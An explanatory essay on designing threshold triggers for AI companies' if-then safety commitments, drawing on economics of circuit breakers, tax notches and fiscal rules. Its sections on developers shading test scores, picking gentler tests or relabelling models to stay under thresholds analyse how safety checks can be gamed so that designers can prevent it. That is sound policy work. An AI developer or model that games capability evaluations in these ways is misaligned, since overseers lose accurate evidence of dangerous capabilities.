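# Designing threshold triggers for conditional AI safety commitments

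## What a conditional safety commitment is and how its trigger works

A conditional safety commitment, or if-then commitment, is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition holds. Since 2023, a number of companies that develop advanced AI have made such promises about their own models. Under a typical commitment, if a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have stronger protections in place against theft of the model and misuse by customers. Until a model reaches that point, the company only has to maintain its ordinary precautions and run the tests that would show when it does.

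The trigger is the whole rule that sets off the action. It specifies what someone measures, who does it, when, and against which threshold. Outside AI, American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall far enough in a day, and European governments have promised to correct budget deficits above a fixed share of national income. Those rules have been used for decades, and people have tried to get around them. The oldest AI rule dates from September 2023.

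### The parts of a trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains a fairly complete version of the bioweapon commitment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied Version 2.2 from May 2025 until it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

The measure in that policy was a set of capability evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do. Nobody can test the feared event itself, since that would mean asking amateurs to build and release a weapon. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment describes three substitutes. Researchers can have novices attempt laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. They can put a human expert in the model's place, see at which steps advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. Or they can quiz the model on chemistry and biology, which was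 the usual method in 2024. A quiz is far easier than the real task, so a model that fails it is probably not dangerous, but a pass is only weak evidence that a model is.

The threshold is the value of the measure at which the action becomes due. Anthropic described one threshold in words, as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The Carnegie Endowment primer is more quantitative. It describes a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and suggests that a "substantial chance" of success might mean more than 10%.

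Anthropic's own staff tested the models and reported the results to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together made the final decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Staff had to run a full round of tests when a model had four times the "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods) of the last fully tested model, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated.

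The response covered deployment and security. For deployment, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers would be highly unlikely to consistently extract seriously dangerous help. For security, it had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against criminals, terrorists and most hackers, though not against a state that singled the company out. Anthropic expected the security standard alone to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. If the protections were not ready in time, the company would use interim measures. If it could not, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would pause training of any model that was as capable.

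The policy also reversed the burden of proof. Anthropic had to show that a model fell well short of the threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, even without finding that the model could help a weapon-maker. A margin of this kind, which makes the trigger fire before the dangerous level, is called a buffer. Buffers have mattered in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after early-warning tests fired or because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

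Two further parts govern how the response ends. One is the release condition, which must be met before the response stops. Under the 2025 policy, a withdrawn model could return once it met the deployment standard, and paused training could resume once the security standard was in place. The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has a different kind of release condition. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a very powerful model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but it no longer has to delay if it stops believing its lead is significant. This condition depends on what Anthropic believes about its rivals, which outsiders cannot check directly.

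An escape clause is a stated condition under which the company may drop or change the promised response. The wording in the Carnegie Endowment primer would free a company if a rival not bound by the commitment came close to building more capable models. Painter (2025), policy director of the AI-testing nonprofit METR, described an early version in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. Under that version, a company that continued because it thought stopping would be worse would have to notify the authorities, argue for state intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was now real. These duties are useful mainly because they make the clause embarrassing to invoke.

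### Four triggers side by side

Rules outside AI have the same parts. The table compares Anthropic's 2025 bioweapon commitment with a circuit breaker (a rule that halts trading when a price moves by a set amount), the European Union's deficit limit, and the American rule that extends unemployment benefits when the labour market is weak.

| Trigger | Who measures, and how often | Response | When the response ends | Who bears its cost |
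|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close | Stock exchanges, continuously, from public prices | Trading in US shares halts | After 15 minutes | Investors who want to trade |
| An EU country's deficit exceeds 3% of GDP | National statistical offices, checked by the EU's statistics agency, twice a year | The EU can open a procedure that requires correction | When EU governments judge the deficit durably corrected | The country's government, taxpayers and users of public services |
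| In a US state, the share of insured workers drawing benefits averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and 120% of its level in the two previous years | State agencies, weekly, from benefit claims | Up to 13 more weeks of benefits | When the rate no longer qualifies, after at least 13 weeks | Federal and state governments, usually half each |
| An AI model might significantly help people with basic training obtain and deploy a weapon of mass destruction | Anthropic, after a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of improvements | Stronger security and deployment safeguards | Emergency restrictions end once the safeguards are in place | Anthropic, and customers who lose access |

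No single trader sets the S&P 500, and anyone can recompute it. A government has an interest in its own deficit figure, so a second agency checks it. State officials count benefit claims, but they are less tempted to keep the count low because their residents gain from the response and the federal government pays much of the cost. In the last row, one company writes the threshold, designs the test, runs it, interprets the result and pays for the response. The tests are partly secret, often for good reason, and their results, unlike a share price, require judgment to interpret.

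The AI company also loses time to competitors, which most of the other parties bearing the burden do not. Painter said one developer with about 30 staff worried that it might have to stop all research and move everyone onto meeting the proposed security requirements.

### Why attach a condition at all

The argument for a conditional commitment, despite these difficulties, is that strong safeguards are expensive and people disagree about when, or whether, the dangers will arrive. Unlike an outright promise, a condition lets a company delay the expense until there is evidence that the safeguards are needed. Painter argued that someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are far off should have little objection to such a commitment, because it requires almost nothing beyond testing if they are right and provides a plan if they are wrong.

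Quick, inexpensive safeguards therefore need no trigger. If they would remove a risk, developers should adopt them as soon as that risk looks at all plausible. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, makes this one of the criteria for a good if-then commitment. Conditions are for protections that are expensive or slow to prepare, against very large harms. As a rough guide, Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion.

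Timing is the weak point of a conditional commitment. A company cannot build security against determined thieves in the week after a bad test result, so the evidence has to come well before the danger does. Written thresholds may help by giving the company something to plan towards. In Painter's experience of advising developers, executives hire more people to work on safeguards when they see that missing ones could hold up their next model. Nobody has measured this effect, but if it is real, it helps even if the trigger never fires. For harms that build up through many small incidents, there may be no moment at which a trigger should fire, and the Carnegie Endowment primer concedes that if-then commitments suit those harms poorly.

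### Origins and spread

In early 2023, METR, with advice from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others, formulated the basic request to companies under the name "responsible scaling policy". Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea. Much of its present vocabulary comes from the two Carnegie papers of September and December 2024, although Karnofsky credits an earlier paper with the phrase "if-then commitments". In the Carnegie papers, a tripwire capability is an AI ability that could pose a serious catastrophic risk and would therefore call for strong and possibly costly protections. Karnofsky sketched six: two on chemical and biological weapons, two on cyberattacks, one on mass persuasion and one on the automation of AI research.

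The December paper also introduced the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. One example is having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Once a model passes, there is no practical way to show that it lacks the dangerous ability, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should then act as if the model may well have it.

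In May 2024, after the first company policies but before these papers, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate mitigation, explain how it chose them, monitor how close its models were to them, and publish its framework by a later summit in France in early 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. Each company could choose its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government.

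METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that by December 2025 four more companies had joined and twelve had published a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. At that time, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind.

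Laws in California and the EU now support this practice. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable models, and following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to meet them. Companies that sign the Code must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The passages METR quotes from these texts do not specify where a threshold must be set.

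Companies therefore define their bioweapon thresholds against different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so its answer depends on what else is available. These baselines will diverge as AI spreads, because a model no more helpful than its released competitors adds a great deal to the tools of 2021 but almost nothing to the tools of today.

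### What a threshold can measure

All of these are capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares them with thresholds on risk and on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, hold that failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. An AI equivalent might forbid a model from raising the probability of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Risk thresholds come closest to what people care about, but estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk creates an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

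Training compute, by contrast, is known early and easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of danger. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as posing systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only in this way, as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Capabilities fall in between on both counts, and the researchers recommend that companies decide what risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and use those capabilities as the working trigger.

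A forecast threshold is triggered by what someone expects to happen. An early OpenAI framework required tighter security if the company reached, or forecast that it would reach, a "high" level of risk. Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research can be met if the company observes "or expects" a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided that automation is a plausible cause. Forecasts allow more time for slow responses, but on the day of the decision an outsider can check only the forecaster's reasoning.

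### How a trigger can fail

A trigger can fire when the model is not dangerous (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it is (a missed trigger). Capability evaluations can overstate a model's ability if it memorised similar problems during training, or understate it if the testers did not find the prompts, tools or fine-tuning that would have brought out its full ability.

Setting the trigger below the dangerous level creates a buffer, which misses fewer dangerous models but flags more harmless ones. Suppose a test runs from 0 to 100, a true ability of 60 is dangerous, and scores are normally distributed around true ability with a standard deviation of 5 points. With the trigger at 60, a model whose true ability is exactly 60 scores below it half the time. With the trigger at 50, that model scores below it only about 2% of the time, but a harmless model with a true ability of 50 sets off the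 response in half of all tests.

Manipulation means changing the reading, or the rule that produces it, to influence the outcome. It includes choosing a gentler test or a convenient date, and shading, which is reporting a value more favourable than one's best estimate. In the example above, a developer that shades every score by 5 points raises the dangerous model's chance of escaping the trigger from about 2% to about 16%. Scores ordinarily vary by at least 5 points, so a single result would not reveal the shading.

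A commitment is credible if others have good reason to believe that the response will follow when it is due. Even an accurate and honest trigger can lack credibility, because the company may decline to carry out the response. An advocate of these commitments, writing in the Carnegie Endowment primer, expects that in the long run voluntary promises alone will not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Vagueness further weakens credibility, since nobody can catch a company breaking a promise that has no clear meaning. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks and found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or check afterwards whether it had kept its word. A framework that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median. Five leading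 companies have since published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that some of them lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

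## Theory: how people behave when they can see a threshold coming

A precise threshold lets outsiders check whether a company has kept its promise, but it also lets everyone affected see the response coming and prepare for it. Economists have worked out the consequences mainly for stock markets, taxes and bank supervision. People may hurry to act before the response begins, or bias the measurement so that the response is never triggered. A price or a forecast can also fail as a measure even when everyone is honest, because people take the expected response into account when they trade or forecast.

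### Acting before the response begins

Suppose an investor needs to sell shares today and knows that the exchange will halt trading if the market falls a little further. Selling immediately costs $1 a share, because few buyers are present. Waiting costs nothing if the market stays open, but a halt would cost the investor $10 a share. The investor should sell as soon as the chance of a halt exceeds 10%. When many investors reason this way, their sales push the price down and raise the chance of a halt, so people who had been willing to run a 12% or 15% risk start selling too. Economists call this the magnet effect: the threshold makes a halt more likely.

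*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) presents an early model of the effect. The model assumes that investors can see the price approaching a known limit and cannot wait until after the halt to trade. It also assumes that the market absorbs orders less easily early on, because otherwise investors could bring their trades forward without moving the price much. If a smaller market trades the same assets, some investors move there, and the volatility shifts to that market.

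Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive a magnet effect without assuming that anyone has to sell. Their model has two groups of investors who share the same information but disagree about how fast dividends will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. Borrowing is safe only while the optimists can sell quickly after bad news. They can't sell once the market closes, and a large enough fall would wipe them out, so they must repay every loan before the halt. The pessimists must then be willing to put all their wealth into shares, so the price at the halt drops to what they think the shares are worth, however little of the total wealth they own. The optimists see this coming and start selling earlier, and each piece of bad news moves the price more than it otherwise would.

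In the paper's main example, a 5% fall closes the market for the rest of the day, and the optimists hold 90% of the wealth. Without a circuit breaker, daily volatility peaks at about 3.2%. With one, volatility at the threshold reaches 6% a quarter of the way through the day, but only 4.5% three-quarters of the way through, when the halt would be shorter. Chen and colleagues measure the magnet effect as the increase in the chance of hitting the threshold within the next 10, 30 or 90 minutes, compared with the same market without a circuit breaker. The increase is negligible far from the threshold and grows as the price approaches, then disappears when the price is so close that it would almost certainly have reached the threshold anyway. Data from before a rule existed will therefore understate how often the rule fires, so a regulator who relies on them may set the threshold too tight.

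Even in this model, the magnet effect depends on the type of threshold and on the assumptions. A limit on price rises has the opposite effect, making its own threshold less likely to be hit. The results for price falls depend on the assumption that losses during the halt have no upper limit. With a cap on losses, optimists can keep some of their loans. The magnet effect then remains if optimists own 30% or 60% of the wealth, but at 90%, the share in the main example, the circuit breaker raises prices and lowers volatility. The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), adds supporting market data and finds that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 tests from elsewhere, with mixed results: 21 found the effect.

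In other models, trading halts help. *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam's review for the British government, describes two in which well-informed traders withdraw from a turbulent market because they cannot tell what price they will get. A pause lets orders accumulate and brings those traders back. Draus and Van Achter (2012), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Runs*, model investors who might need cash later and sell now only because they fear that others will. If the circuit breaker is tight enough, it blocks these early sales, and investors sell only when they need the money.

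However, a tight limit can backfire in the same setting. According to *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024), a tight limit works best when a later cash shortage is moderately likely. If a shortage is possible but unlikely, a tight limit mainly caps early sellers' losses, which encourages people to sell early.

#### The AI counterpart

An AI developer might start a training run or release a model shortly before a limit would forbid it. The developer has more to gain from rushing if the limit exempts existing runs and models. Anthropic's 2025 policy could have required the company to withdraw a model already on sale, so releasing it early would not have secured much. The incentive to rush is strongest for developers that publish their models' weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

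The magnet effect reinforces itself only when many people respond to the same measure, as investors do with a stock index. A single company watching its own test scores wouldn't set off this feedback, but an industry-wide limit might, since each developer that speeds up gives the others a reason to do the same before the limit arrives. Investors can sell in seconds, whereas a large training run takes months and needs chips ordered long in advance, so a late rush would mostly involve decisions that a company can bring forward quickly, such as release dates. Developers would have more reason to avoid a pause, however, because it might have no fixed end, while most American trading halts last 15 minutes.

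Developers could also copy the traders who move to a second market, for instance by using a model internally when a rule covers only public release. Subrahmanyam (1997) modelled large investors who place smaller orders to avoid setting off a halt. Similarly, if a rule required tests only after a large jump in computing power, a developer could train a series of models, each slightly larger than the last. Anthropic's 2025 policy prevented this by measuring growth from the last fully tested model.

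Sometimes a commitment is meant to make developers act early. Painter described executives who hired people to build safeguards because they could see a threshold approaching, and these executives were responding to the same incentive as the investors. A designer who wants more preparation and less rushing should make sure that a developer with its safeguards ready can continue, and that one without them gains nothing by starting early.

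Financial economists have suggested making the trigger harder to anticipate or less dependent on a single number. Draus and Van Achter mention a 1995 proposal by Subrahmanyam to randomise halts. In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the magnet effect is weaker when a halt depends on volatility instead of the price level. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen similarly told Vereckey that regulators should set limits relative to a market's normal fluctuations and look for direct signs that trading has broken down. An AI company could have outsiders choose the date of a test at random. Hiding the threshold would be harder to justify, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had kept its promise.

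### Shading the measurement

Tax law has many thresholds that people can see coming. Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, describes an American tax credit for retirement savings. For a married couple with an income of $30,000, the credit was worth 50% of contributions up to $2,000. At $30,001 the rate fell to 20%, so one extra dollar of income could cost the couple $600. Tax economists call this kind of sharp threshold, where the full response begins at once, a notch. Under a graded response, the cost would have risen step by step with income.

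Just above a notch, people would have more money after tax if they earned less. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, show that people somewhat further above it should also move down, up to the point where the gain no longer justifies the lost income or effort. This produces bunching, an unusually large number of reported values just on the favourable side of the threshold, with a gap on the other side.

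A simple model applies this to an AI developer. Suppose the developer knows its system's true score and can shade it by reporting a score lower by d. Shading imposes a burden of k·d² on the developer, where k represents how hard it is to shade without detection. A small reduction may only require choosing between two defensible test procedures, while a large one requires more people to cooperate or stay quiet. The response triggered by crossing the threshold imposes a burden of C.

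Under a sharp threshold, a developer whose true score is g above the line has two sensible options. It can report honestly and lose C by carrying out the response, or shade its score just enough to get under the line and lose k·g². Shading loses less whenever g is less than √(C/k). With k = 4 and C = 1, every developer less than 0.5 above the threshold shades, and those further up report honestly. If C rises to 4, this window doubles to 1.0.

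Now suppose the response starts at the threshold and grows in proportion to how far the reported score exceeds it, so that the developer loses s for each unit above the threshold. Shading the score slightly more saves s per unit but adds a loss of 2k·d per unit from the shading itself. The developer stops where the two are equal, at d = s/(2k), which is 0.125 when k = 4 and s = 1. Every developer above the threshold shades by this amount, except those close enough to reach the threshold with less.

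| True score above the threshold | Sharp threshold: shading | Sharp threshold: cost of the response that follows | Graded response: shading | Graded response: cost of the response that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.475 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.375 |

Neither design is better in every respect. Suppose true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2 above the threshold, so that honest developers would face an average response of 1 under either rule. Average shading is about 0.06 with the sharp threshold and 0.12 with the graded response, but a quarter of developers escape the response completely under the sharp threshold. With the graded response, almost everyone shades, but few escape, and an observer who knows s and k can correct the reports. However, the graded response is weak for models just above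 the threshold, which may be inadequate if those models are already dangerous.

A fixed cost for any dishonesty, such as the chance that an employee reports it, affects the two rules differently. Under the graded response, the best a developer can do is save 0.125 at a cost of 0.0625, a net gain of 0.0625, so any larger fixed cost eliminates shading. Under the sharp threshold, a fixed cost of 0.0625 only shrinks the window from 0.5 to 0.48. Whistleblower protection should therefore reduce shading more under a graded rule, at least when the individual steps are small.

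A buffer helps with a sharp threshold. If the trigger sits at least √(C/k) below the dangerous level, no developer with a dangerous model gains by shading it below the trigger. With the numbers above, the buffer must be 0.5, or 1.0 for the more expensive response. In this theoretical model, raising k, for example through outside testing, and lowering C also reduce the incentive to shade. A company that has already built its safeguards has less reason to shade because it has already paid for most of the response.

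Slemrod concludes that notches are worse for society than gradual schedules unless ease of administration or visibility matters. Both matter a good deal for AI commitments. Outsiders can check a single threshold more easily than a sliding scale, and some responses can't be gradual, since a company either releases a model or does not.

Sharp lines also encourage people to redesign products so that they fall on the favourable side. Slemrod reports that Indonesia's favourable tax treatment of motorcycles led to three-wheeled motorcycles with benches for up to eight passengers, and that Chile's higher tax on cars led to panel trucks with windows and upholstered rear seats. If only new AI models needed testing, a developer might similarly present a major upgrade as a new version of an old model.

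#### Where the shading model may fail for AI

Developers do not know their models' true scores, and test results vary from one attempt to the next. This makes it hard to aim for a score just below a threshold, but it also lets a developer repeat a test and report the result it prefers. Taxpayers often fail to respond to thresholds even when doing so would clearly save them money. Kleven and Waseem found that about 90% of Pakistani wage earners just above a notch had stayed there. Inattention will limit AI companies' responses much less, because they have specialists working on their thresholds and far more at stake.

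Bunching is also harder to detect in AI. Tax researchers can see it because they have records on a whole country's taxpayers. A few companies testing a few models a year will not produce enough scores to show a cluster below the threshold.

Even a visible cluster of results just below a threshold would not prove dishonesty. In Pakistan, Kleven and Waseem attributed about two-thirds of wage earners' response at tax thresholds to real changes in earnings and the rest to changes in reporting. An AI developer can likewise stay below a bioweapon threshold by removing dangerous biology from the training data. If the removal works, the commitment has achieved its purpose. An evaluator would need to know whether the company changed the model or only how it was tested.

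### When the measure anticipates the response

Using a price set by many traders might avoid relying on a company to assess itself, but *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2010) identifies a problem with this approach that arises even if nobody cheats.

Suppose a supervisor wants to rescue any bank worth less than 50 and leave the others alone, and a rescue adds 20 to a bank's value. If traders expect the supervisor to get this right, a bank worth 40 will trade at 60, because its price includes the rescue. A healthy bank worth 60 also trades at 60, so a supervisor who sees only the price cannot tell which bank needs help. The same problem can arise when a company's board uses the share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive, one of the examples Goldstein (2008) gives in a summary of the paper. If investors expect the board to replace a bad chief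 executive, the price rises and hides how badly the company is doing.

The supervisor can still use the price if it has some information of its own. In the example, the two banks with the same price always differ by 20 in underlying value, so an inspection accurate to within 10 will separate them. An earlier version of the paper, by Goldstein, Bond and Prescott, states more generally that interventions based on prices are feasible only when the gap between the market's information and the supervisor's is not too large. Market information makes inspections more useful but cannot replace them.

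The prospect of a rescue may also discourage people from investigating. A trader who discovers that a bank is weak normally profits by betting against it, but a rescue supports the price and removes much of the profit. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that this can make prices less informative. The published version, *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, finds that a government does best to limit its transparency in some respects. This is hard to reconcile with a public commitment, which relies on transparency to be believed.

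Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, studied bank debt that turns into shares when the share price falls to a set level. Regulators like the idea because it strengthens a struggling bank without public money. But whether the debt converts can depend on what investors expect, even when the bank's condition is the same. Suppose a simplified bank has $75 million left after paying its ordinary creditors, 10 million shares, and $20 million of convertible debt, which becomes 10 million new shares if the price falls to $5. If investors expect no conversion, each share is worth $5.50 ($55 million divided by 10 million), and the debt does not convert. If they expect conversion, each share is worth $3.75 ($75 million divided by 20 million), and the debt converts. The debt holders have a reason to push the price down, because conversion gives them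 shares worth $37.5 million for $20 million of debt.

Favouring the shareholders creates a different problem. If the debt turned into only 2 million shares and the bank had $65 million, the price would be $4.50 without conversion, which should trigger it, and $5.42 with conversion, which should not. No price is consistent with the rule. The contract works reliably only if the new shares are worth exactly $20 million at the trigger price, which here means 4 million shares. Sundaresan and Wang's general condition is that investors expect conversion to transfer no value between shareholders and debt holders. But then conversion does not punish the shareholders or managers for taking too much risk, which was one of its purposes.

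#### Forecasts of AI risk

The same contradiction arises if a safety commitment depends on a forecast of harm. Suppose a panel forecasts the chance that a model will contribute to a disaster in the next year, and the company promises extra safeguards if the forecast reaches 20%. The chance is 40% without the safeguards and 5% with them. If the panel publishes 40%, the company adds the safeguards and the forecast is too high. If it publishes 5%, the company does nothing and the forecast is too low.

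The panel could settle on 20% if it is unclear whether the company will act when the forecast is exactly at the threshold. That forecast is accurate if the company has a 57% chance of adding the safeguards. For a model twice as dangerous, with an 80% chance of disaster that safeguards would cut to 10%, a 20% forecast is also accurate if the company has an 86% chance of acting. Because the published forecast is the same for both models, the company can no longer tell from it how dangerous either would be without the safeguards, which is what it needed to know.

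Asking forecasters for the chance of disaster if the company does nothing removes the contradiction. But nobody can score such a forecast once the company has acted, so forecasters face no penalty for exaggerating the danger to push the forecast over the threshold, or for understating it to prevent a response.

A better option is to forecast something that the response does not change. Safeguards against misuse can prevent a disaster without changing what the underlying model can do, so a forecast of the model's score on a capability evaluation remains meaningful. Ordinary capability thresholds, based on tests of a finished model, avoid this feedback for the same reason. Pausing training brings the problem back, because the model may then never reach the forecast score.

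The financial models also assume that the people who set the price lose money when they are wrong, and that someone else responds to the price. Neither is true of a company that forecasts its own progress, as Anthropic may have to under its threshold for automated AI research. Such a company can also influence the outcome by deciding how much of its research to automate.

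## Theory: when a promise that binds its own author is believed

Suppose the tests were run honestly and a model has clearly crossed the threshold. The developer must then give up revenue, or a lead over its rivals, to keep a promise that it wrote and can rewrite.

### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the best plan for a policymaker to announce may not be the best plan to follow when the time comes to carry it out, a problem known as time inconsistency. As Fischer (1988) recounts, this result undermined economists' earlier argument that policymakers had little need to bind themselves because they could always choose to do what a good rule would have required.

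One of their examples is a government that wants no houses on a flood plain. If people believed it would never build dams there, nobody would move in. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is the better choice. People know this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the dams.

The mathematics is short. The government chooses a policy now (π₁) and another later (π₂), and the public acts now (x₁) and later (x₂). What the public does now depends partly on the later policy it expects. By the time the government chooses π₂, x₁ is in the past, so the government leaves one term out of its calculation:

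(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

Here S is social welfare. The term measures how much the expected policy changes earlier behaviour, multiplied by how much that change matters. Unless the term is zero, the government will depart from its own best plan. Kydland and Prescott stress that this happens even though their policymaker considers the whole future and wants what the public wants, so appointing more conscientious people doesn't solve the problem.

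An AI developer is in a similar position. Suppose a promise to pause at a threshold is worth 30 to the developer, because regulators hold back and safety-minded researchers join. The developer has a 20% chance of reaching the threshold, and would lose 100 by pausing. The promise is worth making, since the expected loss is only 20. But if a model crosses the threshold, the developer already has the 30, and breaking the promise avoids the loss of 100. Regulators and researchers who foresee this will ignore the promise, and the developer will miss out on a net gain of 10. To be believed, it must arrange in advance to lose at least 100 if it breaks its word.

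If customers expect a developer never to withdraw a model, they build their businesses on it, and a withdrawal then does more damage. The people who build on the flood plain create a similar problem.

### Commitment against flexibility

A promise that nobody could break would remove this temptation, but the developer may learn something at the threshold that makes a pause a mistake. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2003; published in *Econometrica* in 2006) analyses this trade-off for a person who decides today which choices to leave open tomorrow. Tomorrow the person will learn how urgent spending is, which nobody else can check, but will also be tempted to overspend. The same mathematics applies to citizens who set limits on a government that knows more than they do but is more inclined to spend.

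A simplified version shows how a cap works. Suppose a developer learns privately how many months it should continue before pausing to build safeguards. Every length from 0 to 10 months is equally likely to be right for society, but the developer always wants 2 months more. If harm grows with the square of the error, the best cap is 8 months. The developer then continues for as long as it wants when the right length is below 6 months, and otherwise stops at 8 months. The right length averages 8 months in the cases where the cap binds, and in general a cap should be right on average in those cases. The cap should be lower when the developer wants more extra time, so if it wanted 3 extra months, the best cap would be 7 months.

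Amador and colleagues prove that a simple cap is the best rule if and only if the likelihood of a need does not fall too steeply as the need grows. In their model, a tempted person values the future at a fraction β of its true worth. If β is 0.5, a need that is 1% greater must be no more than about 3% less likely, at least over the range where the cap does not bind. If β is 0.8, the limit is about 6%, so a cap suits almost any pattern of needs when temptation is mild. When the condition fails, forbidding some intermediate choices as well helps, because most people who lose those choices will move to a lower one.

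### Matching the limit to the penalty

So far the developer has had no way to exceed the cap. Real governments, by the IMF's count, comply with their fiscal limits only about half the time. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) studies a government that can always break its limit. The only deterrent is a penalty of limited size that also hurts society, as higher borrowing costs would.

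The table adds such a penalty to the developer example. Harm is the squared error in months, plus any penalty. The developer calculates its own loss the same way, but measures the error from its preferred date. It will therefore accept a penalty of 9 rather than stop more than 3 months before that date.

| Cap | Largest available penalty | What the developer does | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
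| None | None | Always continues 2 months too long | 4.0 |
| 8 months | 16 or more | Never exceeds the cap | 2.9 |
| 8 months | 9 | Exceeds the cap when more than 9 months would be right (10% of cases) | 4.0 |
| 9 months | 9 | Never exceeds the cap | 3.1 |

With the weaker penalty, the 8-month cap is no better than no cap. The 9-month cap restrains the developer more in the cases that matter most, because the developer sometimes continues for almost 12 months under the 8-month cap. Halac and Yared also conclude, more generally, that a harsher penalty allows a tighter limit and leads to fewer breaches. Anyone who strengthens enforcement should therefore tighten the limit at the same time.

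The best cap is sometimes one that the developer will occasionally break. Suppose that in 1% of cases it would be right to continue for 20 months, perhaps because the country urgently needs the model for its defence. For the developer to respect the cap even then, it would have to be 19 months, which would not restrain the developer in ordinary cases and would leave average harm at almost 4.0. If the 9-month cap stays and the developer breaks it in those rare cases, incurring the penalty, average harm falls to about 3.2. Halac and Yared find that the best rule allows some breaches when penalties are weak and extreme needs are relatively unlikely, so a breach does not prove that someone set the limit badly.

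They also find that the penalty for a breach should be either zero or the maximum, because intermediate penalties harm society without restraining the government enough. This finding is about the penalty for breaking a commitment, so the response that the commitment requires can still be graded.

A company that writes its own safety policy may face no outside enforcer. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2017) examines this harder case, in which the punishment must also be one that people would actually carry out. Customers may threaten to leave a developer that breaks its promise, but they would give up a model they find useful. Employees who threaten to resign would lose their salaries and shares. The real penalty may therefore be much smaller than the threatened one.

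A larger penalty for breaking a promise can also deter companies from making a strong one. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies the cost of breaking a promise as a key reason governments avoid strong commitments on exchange rates. Similarly, an AI company making a voluntary promise can choose a weak or vague one.

### Charging a price for the way out

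An escape clause can permit what would otherwise be a breach, while attaching a penalty to it. For example, a government can hand monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keep the power to dismiss the banker if it accepts the political damage. In ordinary times, the prospect of that damage protects the banker. In a severe crisis, the government would rather accept the damage than the banker's policy, so the banker changes the policy. A rigid rule might be less credible, because people know that the government would abandon it in a bad enough crisis and can't tell what would follow.

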